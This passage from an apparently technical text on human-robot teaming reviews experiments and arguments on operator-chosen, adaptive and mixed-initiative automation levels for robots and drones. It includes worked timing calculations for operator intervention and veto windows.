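### Joystick, autonomy or a choice between them

In a later experiment at the University of Birmingham, Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016) tested the same idea with a single robot and took more care to rule out other explanations. In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, they asked people, who saw only a map and a video feed from the robot, to drive a simulated wheeled robot through an 11 by 13.5 metre maze and back.

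Each participant completed the course three times. In one run, they steered entirely by joystick. In another, they clicked on destinations and the robot drove itself there. In the other, they could press a button at any time to switch between the two. The researchers varied the order of the runs so that practice and tiredness would not favour one arrangement.

The researchers also created problems for both the robot and the operator. In one part of the maze, they added random errors to the robot's laser readings, which made it worse at working out its position and avoiding obstacles. In another part, they gave the operator ten cards showing pairs of three-dimensional shapes and asked whether each pair matched. The operator had to give the cards priority over driving. Each problem occurred once on the way out and once on the way back.

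Of the 24 participants, 23 produced usable data. These were their average results:

| Measure | Joystick only | Autonomy only | Operator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 429.6 seconds | 483.9 seconds | 413.6 seconds |
| Collisions | 2.43 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Time plus 10 seconds per collision | 453.9 seconds | 490.0 seconds | 419.2 seconds |
| Workload rating | 47.8 | 35.2 | 41.4 |

Letting participants switch between joystick and autonomous driving led to faster completion than either mode alone, with about as few collisions as autonomy alone. Participants could generally let the robot drive while they looked at the cards in a second task, then take over when the laser readings became unreliable. With the joystick alone, most collisions happened while people were trying to drive and do the card task at the same time.

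Participants found choosing the control mode more demanding than using autonomy alone, probably because they had to keep deciding whether they or the robot should drive. Many still preferred having the choice, and some described it as more stressful but more fun.

Which of the two fixed arrangements, joystick or autonomy, did better depends on the time penalty for each collision. Chiou and colleagues added ten seconds per collision, which put the joystick ahead. Autonomy took 54.3 seconds longer but had 1.82 fewer collisions, so it would have come out ahead with a penalty of more than about 30 seconds. A collision could easily warrant that penalty in a nuclear plant, one of the settings the researchers have in mind. Letting the operator choose was best on average whatever the penalty, because it had both the shortest time and the fewest collisions.

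The card task also shows that a robot takes up some of its operator's attention even when it is driving itself. Participants took 33.2 seconds to complete a set of cards without a robot and between 39.3 and 41.7 seconds with one. The differences between the three arrangements with a robot were not statistically significant.

The experiment's conditions favoured operator choice. Participants first practised with both problems until they could finish a training course three times without a collision, so they knew what bad laser readings looked like and how to respond. By contrast, the survey operator whose drone has just turned towards the boundary doesn't know what is wrong. The gain over the joystick was also only 16 seconds, or about 4%.

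The autonomy-only arrangement, on the other hand, allowed some manual control. If the robot became stuck in a corner, the experimenter told the participant to free it with the joystick, whereas under a truly fixed arrangement it would have stayed there.

### When higher automation fails

The Birmingham robot had trouble on every run, so its operators had good reason to stay alert. When a system works properly nearly all the time, as many automated systems do, a high level of fixed automation may make routine work easier but leave the operator less prepared for the rare failure.

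Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with software that helps surgeons navigate during an operation. Surgeons with more automation should be faster and more accurate while the software works, but they should have more trouble than surgeons with less automation if it fails.

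If the effect is real, the right level of automation depends on how often the automation fails. Let B be the benefit of extra automation on a mission where it works, C the extra loss on a mission where it fails, and p the probability of failure. The extra automation is worth having only if

(1 − p)B > pC, or equivalently p < B / (B + C).

If a failure loses 99 times as much as a successful mission gains, the automation must fail on fewer than one mission in 100. Designers rarely know these values well, but the formula shows why good average performance is not enough to justify a higher level of automation.

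The main evidence comes from a 2014 meta-analysis by Wickens, Onnasch and two other researchers, which combined the results of 18 experiments comparing different amounts of automation. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the systems by how much was automated and by how well people performed, then calculated Kendall's τ (tau), which measures the correlation between the two rankings. It is +1 if more automation always went with better performance, −1 if it always went with worse performance, and 0 if there was no consistent relationship.

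Routine performance tended to improve as automation increased, with an average τ of 0.51 across 16 studies. When the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, they tended to perform worse if they had been using more automation, with an average τ of −0.34 across nine studies. Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased, with an average τ of −0.29. Workload tended to fall too, but the results varied widely, and in two experiments workload was much higher with more automation.

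These numbers measure how consistent a pattern is, not how large it is, so a value of −0.34 doesn't mean that operators performed 34% worse. The researchers gave two systems equal ranks when a study found no statistically significant difference between them, so the rankings may omit real differences in small studies.

The trade-off was stronger in the six studies where added automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. On the survey site, this is the difference between software that highlights a drone with a weak battery and software that decides to bring it home. In these studies, the average τ was 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. The −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments, because the other four did not report performance after a breakdown.

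The researchers' explanation is that people remember and understand a situation better when they have to choose the actions themselves. If they are right, a designer who expects people to take over after a failure should leave them some of the decisions during normal operation. Having them approve each suggestion would probably not be enough, since people can approve suggestions without thinking.

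### The dispute about expert operators

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, so the effect may not apply to professionals who know their equipment well. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested this with licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. The crews followed realistic procedures with different amounts of computer help. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the prediction. The expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

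Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. In the experiment, a valve in the plant failed while the computer aid kept working, but the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the aid itself. An aid that helps people manage faults might well improve their response to a faulty valve. The experiment also had no measure of routine performance, so nobody could compare it with performance during failures.

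They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators which plant readings were important. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. With only eight crews, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a difference in performance. The operators did report more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation when the researchers asked them directly.

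Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and continued to warn designers that the effect lacks support in complex work. In an earlier exchange, they had argued more broadly that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. They therefore doubted that anyone could predict performance in a power plant from general rules based on laboratory tasks. They preferred to study complex work directly and draw design principles from it.

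The objection about the valve matters less for robots than it might seem. When electromagnetic interference disabled the compass of the drone near Darling Harbour, the automation received bad information from a faulty part, but the person responsible still had to deal with a drone that had stopped behaving as expected. A test in which equipment fails and the aid keeps working is relevant to some robot failures, such as a motor fault that the software correctly reports. It is much less relevant to a planner that selects a bad route with high confidence.

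The other objections are harder to answer. The crews faced a valve fault in every scenario, so after the first one they may have expected trouble, unlike an operator whose robot has worked perfectly for months. Eight crews are also too few to show that an effect is absent. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that the student results apply unchanged to experts, but it does not show that experts are immune.

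Evidence from drones is thin and doesn't clearly settle the dispute. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that one of their 18 studies conflicts with the lumberjack pattern. In that study, Calhoun, Draper and Ruff (2009) had only six participants route simulated drones. Routine performance was worse with more automation, and situation awareness did not change. A drone operator would do better to rehearse failures on the actual system than to assume that either side is right.

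### The case for restriction

So far, the experiments mostly favour giving operators more choice, but a restricted interface has advantages, such as being easier to test. If an operator can give a team only one of three superplays, the designers have three commands to check. If the operator can give each robot any of three plays, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations for four robots and 3⁸ = 6,561 for eight. Many of these differ only in which robot runs which play, but that can matter if the robots' paths cross.

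A restricted robot is also easier for other people to predict, including a colleague who takes over halfway through a shift. A nearby crane driver could learn that a survey drone will only follow its strip, hover or go home. If the operator can steer it anywhere, the driver has to allow for more possibilities.

Extra commands also give operators more chances to make mistakes. The Melbourne light-show pilot could send a command to no drones only because the software let the pilot choose which drones would receive it.

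Each command also adds to the training, because everyone who supervises the robots must learn it and practise it often enough to use it under pressure. Getting enough practice is particularly hard with manual steering, which operators of reliable robots seldom need. The Birmingham participants chose well between joystick and autonomy after thorough training in both. An organisation that can't provide similar practice may get less benefit from offering the choice, and may even be safer without a joystick.

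The US Federal Aviation Administration has considered restricting manual control for similar reasons. In August 2025 it proposed a rule, known as Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. People would supervise highly automated aircraft through simplified controls, with little or no steering by hand. The final rule may differ from the proposal. Restricting manual control makes sense when the operator can't see the aircraft and may have a slow command link, but the remaining commands, such as hold, return and land, then have to work in nearly every situation the drone could meet.

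A designer can restrict some commands more than others. For the four survey drones, a designer might sensibly provide a short list of plays for routine work, waypoints for one selected drone at a time, and a button that pauses all four without the operator having to select them. The operator could then get a drone past the crane without planning four routes by hand.

Trials can help the designer decide which commands to remove. The designer could give trained operators a flexible interface, introduce realistic faults, and record each time they abandon a play for waypoints. If they keep doing so in the same place, the play needs improvement, and removing the waypoints would leave the operators with no way around the problem. If they never need waypoints for a task, even during the faults, the designer can remove them from that task with little loss. The trials should use as many robots as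 the operator will actually supervise, since an interface that works well with four may offer no advantage with eight.

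## When the automation adjusts its own level

Choosing the level of automation takes time and attention, which an operator with many robots may not have. Adaptive automation leaves the choice to software. On the survey site, if the operator falls behind on approval requests, the software might let all four drones avoid obstacles without approval, then start requesting it again once the operator catches up.

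In simulators, people generally report lower workload with adaptive automation than with fixed automation, and they often perform better. There is much less evidence that it works better than letting operators choose the level themselves. A system that changes level at the wrong moment can also compete with the operator for control of the robot.

### From trigger to change

*Enhancing the effectiveness of human robot teaming with a closed loop system* (2019) compares adaptive automation to a thermostat. An adaptive system can measure the operator's workload and make the robot do more when the workload gets too high, much as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets too cold. The designer has to choose what to measure, what reading should cause a change, what the change will be and when to undo it.

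A trigger sets off a change in the automation's level. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* lists five kinds, shown here with examples from the survey site.

| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mission event | A drone loses its satellite positioning signal | Covers only events that the designers foresaw, and ignores how well the operator is coping |
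| Operator performance | The operator leaves two requests unanswered | Takes time to collect enough observations |
| Physiological signal | The operator's heart rate rises | Has many possible causes |
| Model of the operator | A model predicts overload when three drones reach difficult areas together | May not fit this particular operator |
| Mixture | Requests go unanswered while heart rate rises | Harder to test, and harder for the operator to predict |

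A simple event trigger can work well. The same paper describes a 1997 experiment in which Hilburn and colleagues gave military air traffic controllers software that worked out descent paths for aircraft. Measurements of the controllers' pupils and heart rates indicated lower workload when the software came on only in heavy traffic than when it was on all the time. This may be because advisory software is one more thing to watch, which is worthwhile only when there is enough work for it to take over.

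The threshold is the reading at which the automation changes its level. If the threshold is too sensitive, the system will interrupt people who are coping, and if it isn't sensitive enough, help will arrive too late.

A change in automation level should relieve whatever is overloading the operator. *What to Automate* (2013) advises designers to match the type of automation to the mental resources the task uses. If the survey operator has too much to look at, letting the drones avoid obstacles without approval reduces that load, while showing a new panel of suggestions adds to it.

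When extra automation is wrong, the effect depends on whether it supplies information or decisions. Rovira and colleagues (2007), whose work the command-and-control paper summarises, gave people in a simulated battle an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. People's accuracy fell drastically when the aid recommended a wrong decision, but not when it only supplied information. Wrong recommendations did more damage when the aid was right 80% of the time, probably because people had less reason to check it. An overloaded operator has less time to check, so software that starts making decisions at the busiest moments needs to be very reliable.

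The system also needs a rule for when to return to its previous level of automation. Suppose the survey software stops requesting approval when two requests have gone unanswered, and starts again as soon as no unanswered requests remain. Stopping the requests clears the backlog, so the software immediately starts them again and the cycle repeats. A better rule would use a different threshold for each direction and a minimum time between changes. For example, the software might resume requests only after the operator has dealt promptly with all other messages for two minutes. It should also announce the change, because the operator will have to start answering requests again.

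### The reconnaissance experiment

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, compared a performance trigger with manual control and fixed automation. Sixteen young adults each completed twelve five-minute simulated reconnaissance missions with one drone and one ground vehicle. They had to identify 20 targets in the drone's pictures, with six seconds for each, and deal with the ground vehicle the seven times it stopped. They also had to answer radio messages and press the space bar whenever an icon moved on the map.

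The map task tested whether participants were keeping track of the wider situation. People often miss changes on a screen when they are attending to something else. In a preliminary experiment without automation, participants noticed 35% of the icon movements that happened while they were working on the drone's pictures, but only 13% of those that happened while the ground vehicle's status bar was flashing to alert them. One robot's request for help can therefore cause an operator to miss another robot's error, such as a drone turning towards the site boundary.

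In the main experiment, the automation was software that identified the targets. It stayed off in the manual missions and came on halfway through every fixed mission. In the adaptive missions, the system turned it on at the halfway point only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four icon movements. Once on, the software stayed on until the end, so the experiment did not test a rule for turning it off again.

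These were the average results, with the first two rows covering the second half of each mission:

| Measure | Manual | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon movements noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both kinds of automation beat manual control on all three measures. Adaptive automation also beat fixed automation on icon movements and workload, but the difference on the questions was not statistically significant.

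Adaptive automation had an advantage over manual control because the software took over a demanding task, but its advantage over fixed automation is harder to explain. Parasuraman and colleagues credit that advantage to help arriving when people needed it, but nearly everyone needed it. When the radio task was hard, every participant fell below the threshold. When it was easier, the software stayed off for three participants the first time and one the second. Target recognition therefore came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, at the same point as in the fixed missions.

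The timing was the same in 94% of missions, so better timing can't explain a gain of 15 percentage points. Leaving out the participants who hadn't needed help did not change the statistical results. The cause is unclear, and with only 16 participants, chance may have played a part. The experiment is good evidence for giving busy operators more automation, but weaker evidence for making that automation adaptive.

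Four icon movements are also a small sample on which to base a decision. Someone who notices half of all changes in the long run has a 31% chance of noticing fewer than two out of four, and so of receiving unnecessary help. Someone who notices only a quarter has a 26% chance of noticing at least two, and so of not receiving help they need. Waiting for eight movements would cut the risk of wrongly withholding help to 11%, but at the pace of this experiment that would take the whole five-minute mission.

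A performance trigger is therefore too slow to deal with an emergency directly. The survey drone heading for the boundary would cross it in 12 seconds. The trigger could still help by taking routine work away from the operator earlier in the flight, which would make the operator more likely to see the drone turn.

De Visser and Parasuraman continued this work in *Adaptive Aiding of Human–Robot Teaming* (2011), using target recognition software that sometimes made mistakes. One experiment compared no software, software that was always available, and software that came on only when there was a lot to do. According to Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, participants reported the lowest workload with the adaptive version. By the end, trust in the adaptive version was also higher than trust in the always-available version. However, an operator who trusts fallible software too much may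 stop checking it.

### When the robot and the operator can both switch

In the reconnaissance experiment, the system alone controlled whether the operator got help. In mixed-initiative control, either the operator or the software can change the level of automation at any time. The Birmingham researchers who compared joystick driving, autonomous driving and a free choice between them later built a mixed-initiative system for the same kind of robot.

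Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, describe how it works. A planner calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal if nothing unexpected is in the way. The software subtracts the robot's actual speed to get an error, e, and smooths the error so that a brief hesitation doesn't cause a switch:

Eₜ = αeₜ + (1 − α)Eₜ₋₁

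Here Eₜ is the smoothed error at update t, and α is the weight given to the newest reading. In the first version, the software switched between joystick and autonomous driving whenever the smoothed error exceeded a threshold. The researchers chose α = 0.06 and a threshold of 0.07 metres per second because these values best matched when people had switched by hand in the earlier experiment.

The largest possible error was 0.1 metres per second. If the robot had been moving with no error and then stopped, the smoothed error after n updates would be 0.1(1 − 0.94ⁿ), which first exceeds the switching threshold of 0.07 at the 20th update. If the robot slowed only enough to produce half the maximum error, the software would never switch.

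In a pilot test, this version switched far too often. The researchers replaced it with one based on fuzzy logic, which treats a "large" error as a matter of degree instead of using a sharp cut-off. They also prevented the software from switching while the robot was reversing. A robot backing out of a corner is making no progress towards its goal, but that is a bad time to take control from whoever is driving.

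*Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2021) reports two experiments with the improved version. The first used the same simulated maze, unreliable laser readings and card task as before. Sixteen of the original participants returned seven months later and tried two new arrangements, one in which only the software could switch levels and one in which either the software or the operator could. The researchers compared these runs with the participants' earlier ones, in which only the operator could switch.

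| Measure | Operator switches | Software switches | Either can switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 418.5 seconds | 392.3 seconds | 374.2 seconds |
| Collisions | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Time for a set of cards | 40.0 seconds | 33.2 seconds | 34.5 seconds |
| Workload rating | 43.6 | 28.9 | 33.2 |

Mixed-initiative control was the fastest, and the differences in collisions were not statistically significant. With either new arrangement, participants completed the cards about as fast as when they had no robot to supervise. One participant said that even if they neglected the robot completely, "at least it will do something meaningful".

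The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the software, because everyone had already driven the maze before trying the new arrangements and may have improved with practice. In the mixed-initiative runs, the software made an average of only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches, and for four participants it made none. Even so, a switch at the right moment could save a lot of time, and knowing that the software would step in may have helped people concentrate on the cards.

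The second experiment used a real robot and varied the order of the arrangements so that practice wouldn't skew the comparison. Twelve people drove the robot through a corridor and offices in a simulated search for disaster victims. Toy meerkats stood in for living victims and teddy bears for dead ones, and the participants also had to find hazard signs. A box that wasn't on the robot's map partly blocked one office, shiny surfaces disturbed the laser, and the wireless signal was weak in one room.

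This time mixed-initiative control was not measurably better than letting only the operator switch. The average time was 327.9 seconds when only the operator could switch, 349.5 seconds when either the operator or the automation could, and 366.3 seconds with the joystick alone. Operator-only switching was clearly faster than the joystick, but the differences between mixed-initiative control and the other two were not statistically significant.

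### Conflict for control

Chiou and colleagues think the real robot did worse with mixed-initiative control because the operator and the software had different goals. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it. The software measured only progress towards its goal, the centre of the room, so it scored the detour as poor driving and switched to autonomous control. The operators then switched back to finish looking at the sign.

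Runs averaged 15.1 switches when both the operator and the software could change the automation level, compared with 9.1 when only the operator could. The software made 3.4 of the 15.1. Runs with more software switches tended to take longer (a correlation of 0.68). Conflict with the software may have slowed people down, or the software may have stepped in more often for people who were already struggling. Several participants described the software as intrusive, although they generally trusted it.

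The same thing could happen on the survey site. An operator who takes over a drone to steer it around the crane will leave the planned strip. If the software treats this as a sign that the operator needs help, it may take back control and fly the drone towards the crane. A takeover should therefore suspend any automatic change of level for that drone until the operator releases control. A pause command must lock out the planner for the same reason. The independent monitor that stops the drone crossing the boundary should stay active during a takeover.

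The Birmingham software had to wait a couple of seconds between switches. This did not prevent the conflict, because people often needed longer to finish what they were doing. Chiou and colleagues suggest giving the software more information about the task and the operator's intentions. They also propose letting each side negotiate a switch, so that an operator halfway through a manoeuvre could refuse to give up control. Explaining the reason for each switch might also help.

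They still see a use for software that can change the automation level on its own. Software on the robot can do this when the operator can't because they have fainted or lost the command link. Neither experiment tested these situations, where the case for adaptive automation is probably strongest.

### Combining 35 studies

Johnson combined 35 studies from 2000 to 2025 in a meta-analysis, a statistical method for estimating an average effect across experiments. Because different experiments measure different things, such as seconds, errors or questionnaire scores, a meta-analysis has to convert the results to a common scale. Johnson used an effect size called Hedges' g:

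g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the average scores with and without adaptive automation, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary between people. J is a correction for small samples and is slightly below 1. Johnson set the signs so that a positive value always means an improvement, including for workload, where a lower rating is better.

If workload ratings have a standard deviation of 16 points, an effect of 0.50 would mean that ratings were about 8 points lower with adaptive automation. If scores follow a bell curve, it would also mean that the average person with adaptive automation does better than about 69% of people without it, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

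| Outcome | Effect size | 95% confidence interval | Average person does better than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 69% of the comparison group |
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 64% |
| Safety measures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 | 62% |

The safety measures were mostly indirect, such as situation awareness and responses to failures, because laboratory studies rarely produce accidents. Johnson also found an effect of about 0.40 on trust, with more variation between studies. There was too little evidence to say how adaptive automation affects skills over time.

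The averages are encouraging, but they don't isolate the advantage of adaptive over fixed automation, which is what most designers need to know. Johnson counted a system as adaptive whether the software or the operator changed the level, so the results combine adaptive with adaptable automation. The comparison groups also combined fixed automation with manual control. The advantage over fixed automation alone may be much smaller than the average suggests. In the reconnaissance experiment, for example, adaptive automation raised the share of icon movements noticed by 35 percentage points over manual control but only 15 over fixed automation.

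The paper also leaves out much of what a reader would need to check it. It doesn't list the 35 studies or report how much their results varied, and two studies it cites for the workload finding are missing from its references. All three confidence intervals extend exactly 0.25 either side of the average, which is unlikely for different sets of measurements unless the figures were heavily rounded. The results are best read as a rough sign that flexible automation tends to help, particularly with workload.

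Johnson also reports that triggers based on the operator's state had the strongest effects, followed by event triggers, and that performance triggers had the weakest and least consistent effects. The paper gives no separate figures for these triggers. A plausible reason for the weaker effect of performance triggers is that they can feel like a reprimand, since the software steps in just after the operator makes a mistake.

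### Who should change the level

In 1994, Charles Billings and David Woods raised the main objection to adaptive automation, which is that operators may be unable to predict what it will do. According to the command-and-control paper, a system intended to reduce workload could then increase it, and unexpected changes could make an operator's situation awareness even worse. Operators who are proud of their manual skills may also resent a computer deciding when they can use them. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* also makes people's willingness to delegate responsibility a condition for using adaptive automation.

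Unpredictable automation is particularly dangerous for someone who may need to override a robot. Suppose the survey operator believes that every drone will ask for approval before crossing the road, but the software has stopped asking because the operator seemed busy. The operator has no reason to watch the road and may not think to stop a drone until it has already crossed.

Gloria Calhoun, a researcher at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, argued in *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation* (2022) that operators should choose the level of automation. An operator may know things that no trigger measures, such as that visitors have just arrived at the site gate. An operator who chooses the level also knows what it is.

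Kidwell, Calhoun and colleagues (2012) ran one of the few experiments that directly compared letting people choose the level of automation with having it change according to their performance. When people supervising simulated unmanned vehicles chose the level themselves, their workload increased, but they noticed more changes on the screen and felt more confident in their decisions.

Johnson summarises work by Jürgen Sauer and colleagues that also found some advantages in letting operators choose the level of automation. Under high stress, people who could set the level were more self-confident and used more active strategies. Changes triggered by performance sometimes made people feel more tired, anxious and overloaded than changes triggered by events or chosen by the operator. But in a low-stress setting, no arrangement was clearly better for performance on the main task.

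Supporters of adaptive automation reply that making operators choose the level adds work when they are already busiest, as Vogl and colleagues note about pilots. The command-and-control paper also reports that several simulation studies found no harm to situation awareness from adaptive automation, but says this result may not hold in practice.

The reconnaissance experiment does little to settle this. Participants answered slightly more questions about the situation with adaptive automation than with fixed automation, but the adaptive system was easy to predict because it could make only one change, always at the halfway point and always with an announcement. Billings and Woods worried about systems that could change in several ways at any time.

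The objection is stronger against some adaptive systems than others. If the operator agreed beforehand that the drones would hover whenever the wind exceeded 8 metres per second, the change is easy to predict. A change based on heart rate is much harder, because people don't know exactly when their pulse will cross a threshold. The direction of the change also matters. If the operator doesn't notice that the software has taken over a task, they may lose track of it, but if they don't notice that it has handed one back, nobody is doing the task.

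Designers can make adaptive automation less surprising and still keep some of its benefits. Operators can set the conditions for a change in level before the mission, as with the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a system for US Army helicopter pilots that passed tests in simulators and in flight. For other changes, the system can request permission or give the operator a chance to veto. Either takes some of the operator's attention, but less than noticing the need for a change unaided.

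### What sensors can justify

Physiological triggers could respond faster than performance triggers, perhaps before the operator makes a mistake. Researchers have estimated workload from heart rate, eye movements and electrical brain activity, and some have used these estimates to change the level of automation in simulators.

In *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, Vogl (2026) argues that a change in such a signal justifies a change in automation only if there is evidence that the reading is accurate, that trouble is likely to follow, and that the proposed change would help. Any claim that the system has detected a particular mental state, such as fatigue, also needs evidence.

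Suppose the survey operator's heart rate jumps as a drone turns towards the boundary. The operator may be overloaded, but could also be startled, concentrating hard or have just climbed the stairs. Even if the operator is under strain, they may be dealing with the drone well. And if they aren't, changing how the other three drones behave might distract them when they need to focus on this one.

Adding more sensors doesn't necessarily solve this. If the operator turns suddenly, the movement may disturb several sensors at once, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Comparing each operator with their own normal readings helps, but if the system keeps updating that baseline, an operator who tires slowly over a shift may never appear tired, because the baseline changes as they do.

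Even an accurate detector can cause many unnecessary changes if overload is rare. Suppose the survey operator is overloaded for 3 minutes in every hour. A detector checks once a minute, recognises 90% of overloaded minutes and gives a false alarm in 10% of the others. In an average hour it raises 2.7 correct alarms and 5.7 false ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms are wrong. This would be tolerable if each alarm only delayed a routine message, but not if it changed who was flying a drone.

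Vogl reaches a similar conclusion with the example of a pilot approaching a runway. At first, the pilot's physiological activity is somewhat high, but this is normal for an approach and the flying is accurate, so the system does nothing. Later the pilot looks at a smaller part of the display, answers the radio more slowly and begins to drift off course. The system can't determine whether the cause is fatigue or workload, but it can still predict that the aircraft may drift too far, so it postpones an unimportant reminder until the difficult part is over. It does not take control, because predicting trouble doesn't show that taking control would help.

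The example is hypothetical, and Vogl presents no new data. No one has yet shown that a system with all these checks would work better than a simpler one. But the argument gives designers a sensible limit for now, which is to use physiological signals for small, easily reversed changes and require much stronger evidence before letting them change who controls a robot. If the sensors fail, the system should also report that it can no longer monitor the operator, since the absence of an alarm would otherwise suggest that the operator is fine.

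### Choosing between fixed, adaptable and adaptive automation

A mission can use all three arrangements for different tasks. On the survey site, the monitor that stops drones at the boundary should stay fixed, because the people on the other side need it to work the same way every time. The operator could choose whether each drone needs approval to avoid obstacles. Adaptive automation could hold back routine messages when the operator is busy, since a mistake there would do little harm.

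The table below gives starting points for each task. They are judgements based on the experiments and arguments above, and designers should test them with the people and robots they will use. If the rows conflict, the harm a surprise could cause should usually count most, because an operator who has misunderstood what a robot is doing may not know that it needs an override.

| Consideration | Fixed | Adaptable | Adaptive |
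|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | Steady and manageable | Varies, but leaves the operator time to change the level | Rises so sharply that the operator has no time to change the level |
| Number of robots | Any number, if they do the same predictable task | Few enough for the operator to follow each one | Too many for the operator to follow each one |
| Available time | Too short for a person to respond, so a preset action is necessary | Long enough for the operator to notice a problem and choose a level | Long enough for the trigger to work, but too short for a busy operator to choose |
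| Cost of surprise | High, especially for people near the robot | High for the operator, who must know what the robot is doing | Low, because the change is minor, easy to reverse and clearly announced |

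## Working out whether the operator has time to act

A designer can estimate before a mission whether the operator will have time to prevent a particular kind of harm. The operator must notice the problem, decide what to do and give a command. The command must then reach the robot, and the robot must respond. The intervention works only if

time to notice + time to decide and command + link delay + robot's response time < time to harm.

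The link delay should cover both directions, because the operator's screen shows where the robot was a moment ago. In *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, Crandall and Goodrich put the round trip at about half a second between their laptop and their robot, 5 seconds between Earth and the Moon, and 45 minutes between Earth and Mars.

### The drone and the boundary

The survey drone is 120 metres from the site boundary and flying towards it at 10 metres per second, so it will cross in 12 seconds. We assume the operator takes 5 seconds to notice the turn and the link delay is half a second. At the braking rate assumed earlier, the drone needs 20 metres to stop. It would cover that distance in 2 seconds at full speed, so braking uses up 2 of the 12 seconds.

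That leaves 4.5 seconds to decide and give a command. For this step, the table uses the average times people took to switch strategies in the RoboFlag game, which already include the time spent deciding.

| Commands available | Time to decide and command | Total | Compared with 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints only | 2.47 seconds | 9.97 seconds | 2.03 seconds to spare |
| Free choice of commands | 4.40 seconds | 11.90 seconds | 0.10 seconds to spare |
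| Plays only | 6.55 seconds | 14.05 seconds | 2.05 seconds too late |

With an interface that offers only plays, the drone would stop about 20 metres beyond the boundary, where the people are. These figures are illustrative. Changing strategy in a game is a different task from stopping a drone, and such an interface could be much faster if one of the plays were "stop".

With free choice, the operator needs 11.90 seconds on average, which is just inside the 12-second limit, but will often need longer. If the total times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, the operator will be too late 48% of the time with free choice, 16% with waypoints and 85% with plays. To act in time in 95% of cases, the operator would need an average total time of about 8.7 seconds.

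A designer can reduce the time needed or increase the time available. The next table starts from the free-choice interface and makes one change at a time.

| Change | Time available | Time needed | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Pause button, which takes 1 second to choose and press | 12.0 seconds | 8.5 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| Alarm that cuts the time to notice from 5 seconds to 2 | 12.0 seconds | 8.9 seconds | 3.1 seconds |
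| Route 30 metres further from the boundary | 15.0 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 3.1 seconds |
| Speed of 8 metres per second | 15.0 seconds | 11.5 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

Any one of these changes would reduce late interventions from about half to roughly one in twenty, if the times vary as much as before. At a lower speed, the drone takes longer to reach the boundary and needs less distance to brake, but the survey takes 25% longer. Moving the route inwards leaves a strip of the site unsurveyed. The pause button and the alarm don't slow the survey, and together they cut the time needed to 5.5 seconds.

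If the drone has an independent monitor that takes over 35 metres from the boundary, the operator's deadline comes earlier, 8.5 seconds after the turn. The command has to arrive by then, but the drone can stop later, so the operator no longer has to allow 2 seconds for braking. A pause would arrive after 6.5 seconds, in time. A command chosen from the full set would arrive after 9.9 seconds, by which time the monitor would already have begun an emergency stop.

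### How long a veto window should be

The same calculation applies to a veto. Suppose a survey drone announces an early return to base and starts a 10-second countdown. If the operator takes 5 seconds to notice and 4.40 seconds to decide and respond, and delay adds half a second, a veto takes 9.9 seconds on average. If the times vary as before, almost half of vetoes will arrive too late. The countdown would have to last about 13 seconds for 95% of them to arrive in time.

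With a 3-second countdown, the average operator would not have noticed the message before the drone acted, so the system would nominally be at level 6 but in practice at level 7.

Pressing a button in time is also easier than making a good decision in time. Chen and colleagues describe research in which pilots under time pressure decided faster but less accurately, because they didn't use all the available information. To judge the early return, the survey operator may need to check the battery, the wind and the distance home. If that takes 20 seconds, a 13-second window gives the operator time to object but not to work out whether an objection is justified. Designers should therefore measure how long operators take to reach a correct decision, not their reaction time.

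The operator's window to respond must also end before waiting becomes dangerous. If the drone can safely continue for another minute, a 40-second countdown gives the operator time to decide. If the drone is 3 seconds from hitting a crane, any countdown long enough for the operator to respond would end after the collision. In that case, the designer should let the drone avoid the crane at once and report what it did.

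A rehearsal can show whether a veto window is long enough. The trainer inserts proposals that the operator ought to veto and counts how many the operator stops. Without such a test, an operator's silence could mean that they agreed or that they were dealing with another drone.

### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

An operator with several robots has to divide time between them, and researchers use two quantities to estimate how many robots one person can manage. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring its performance back up.

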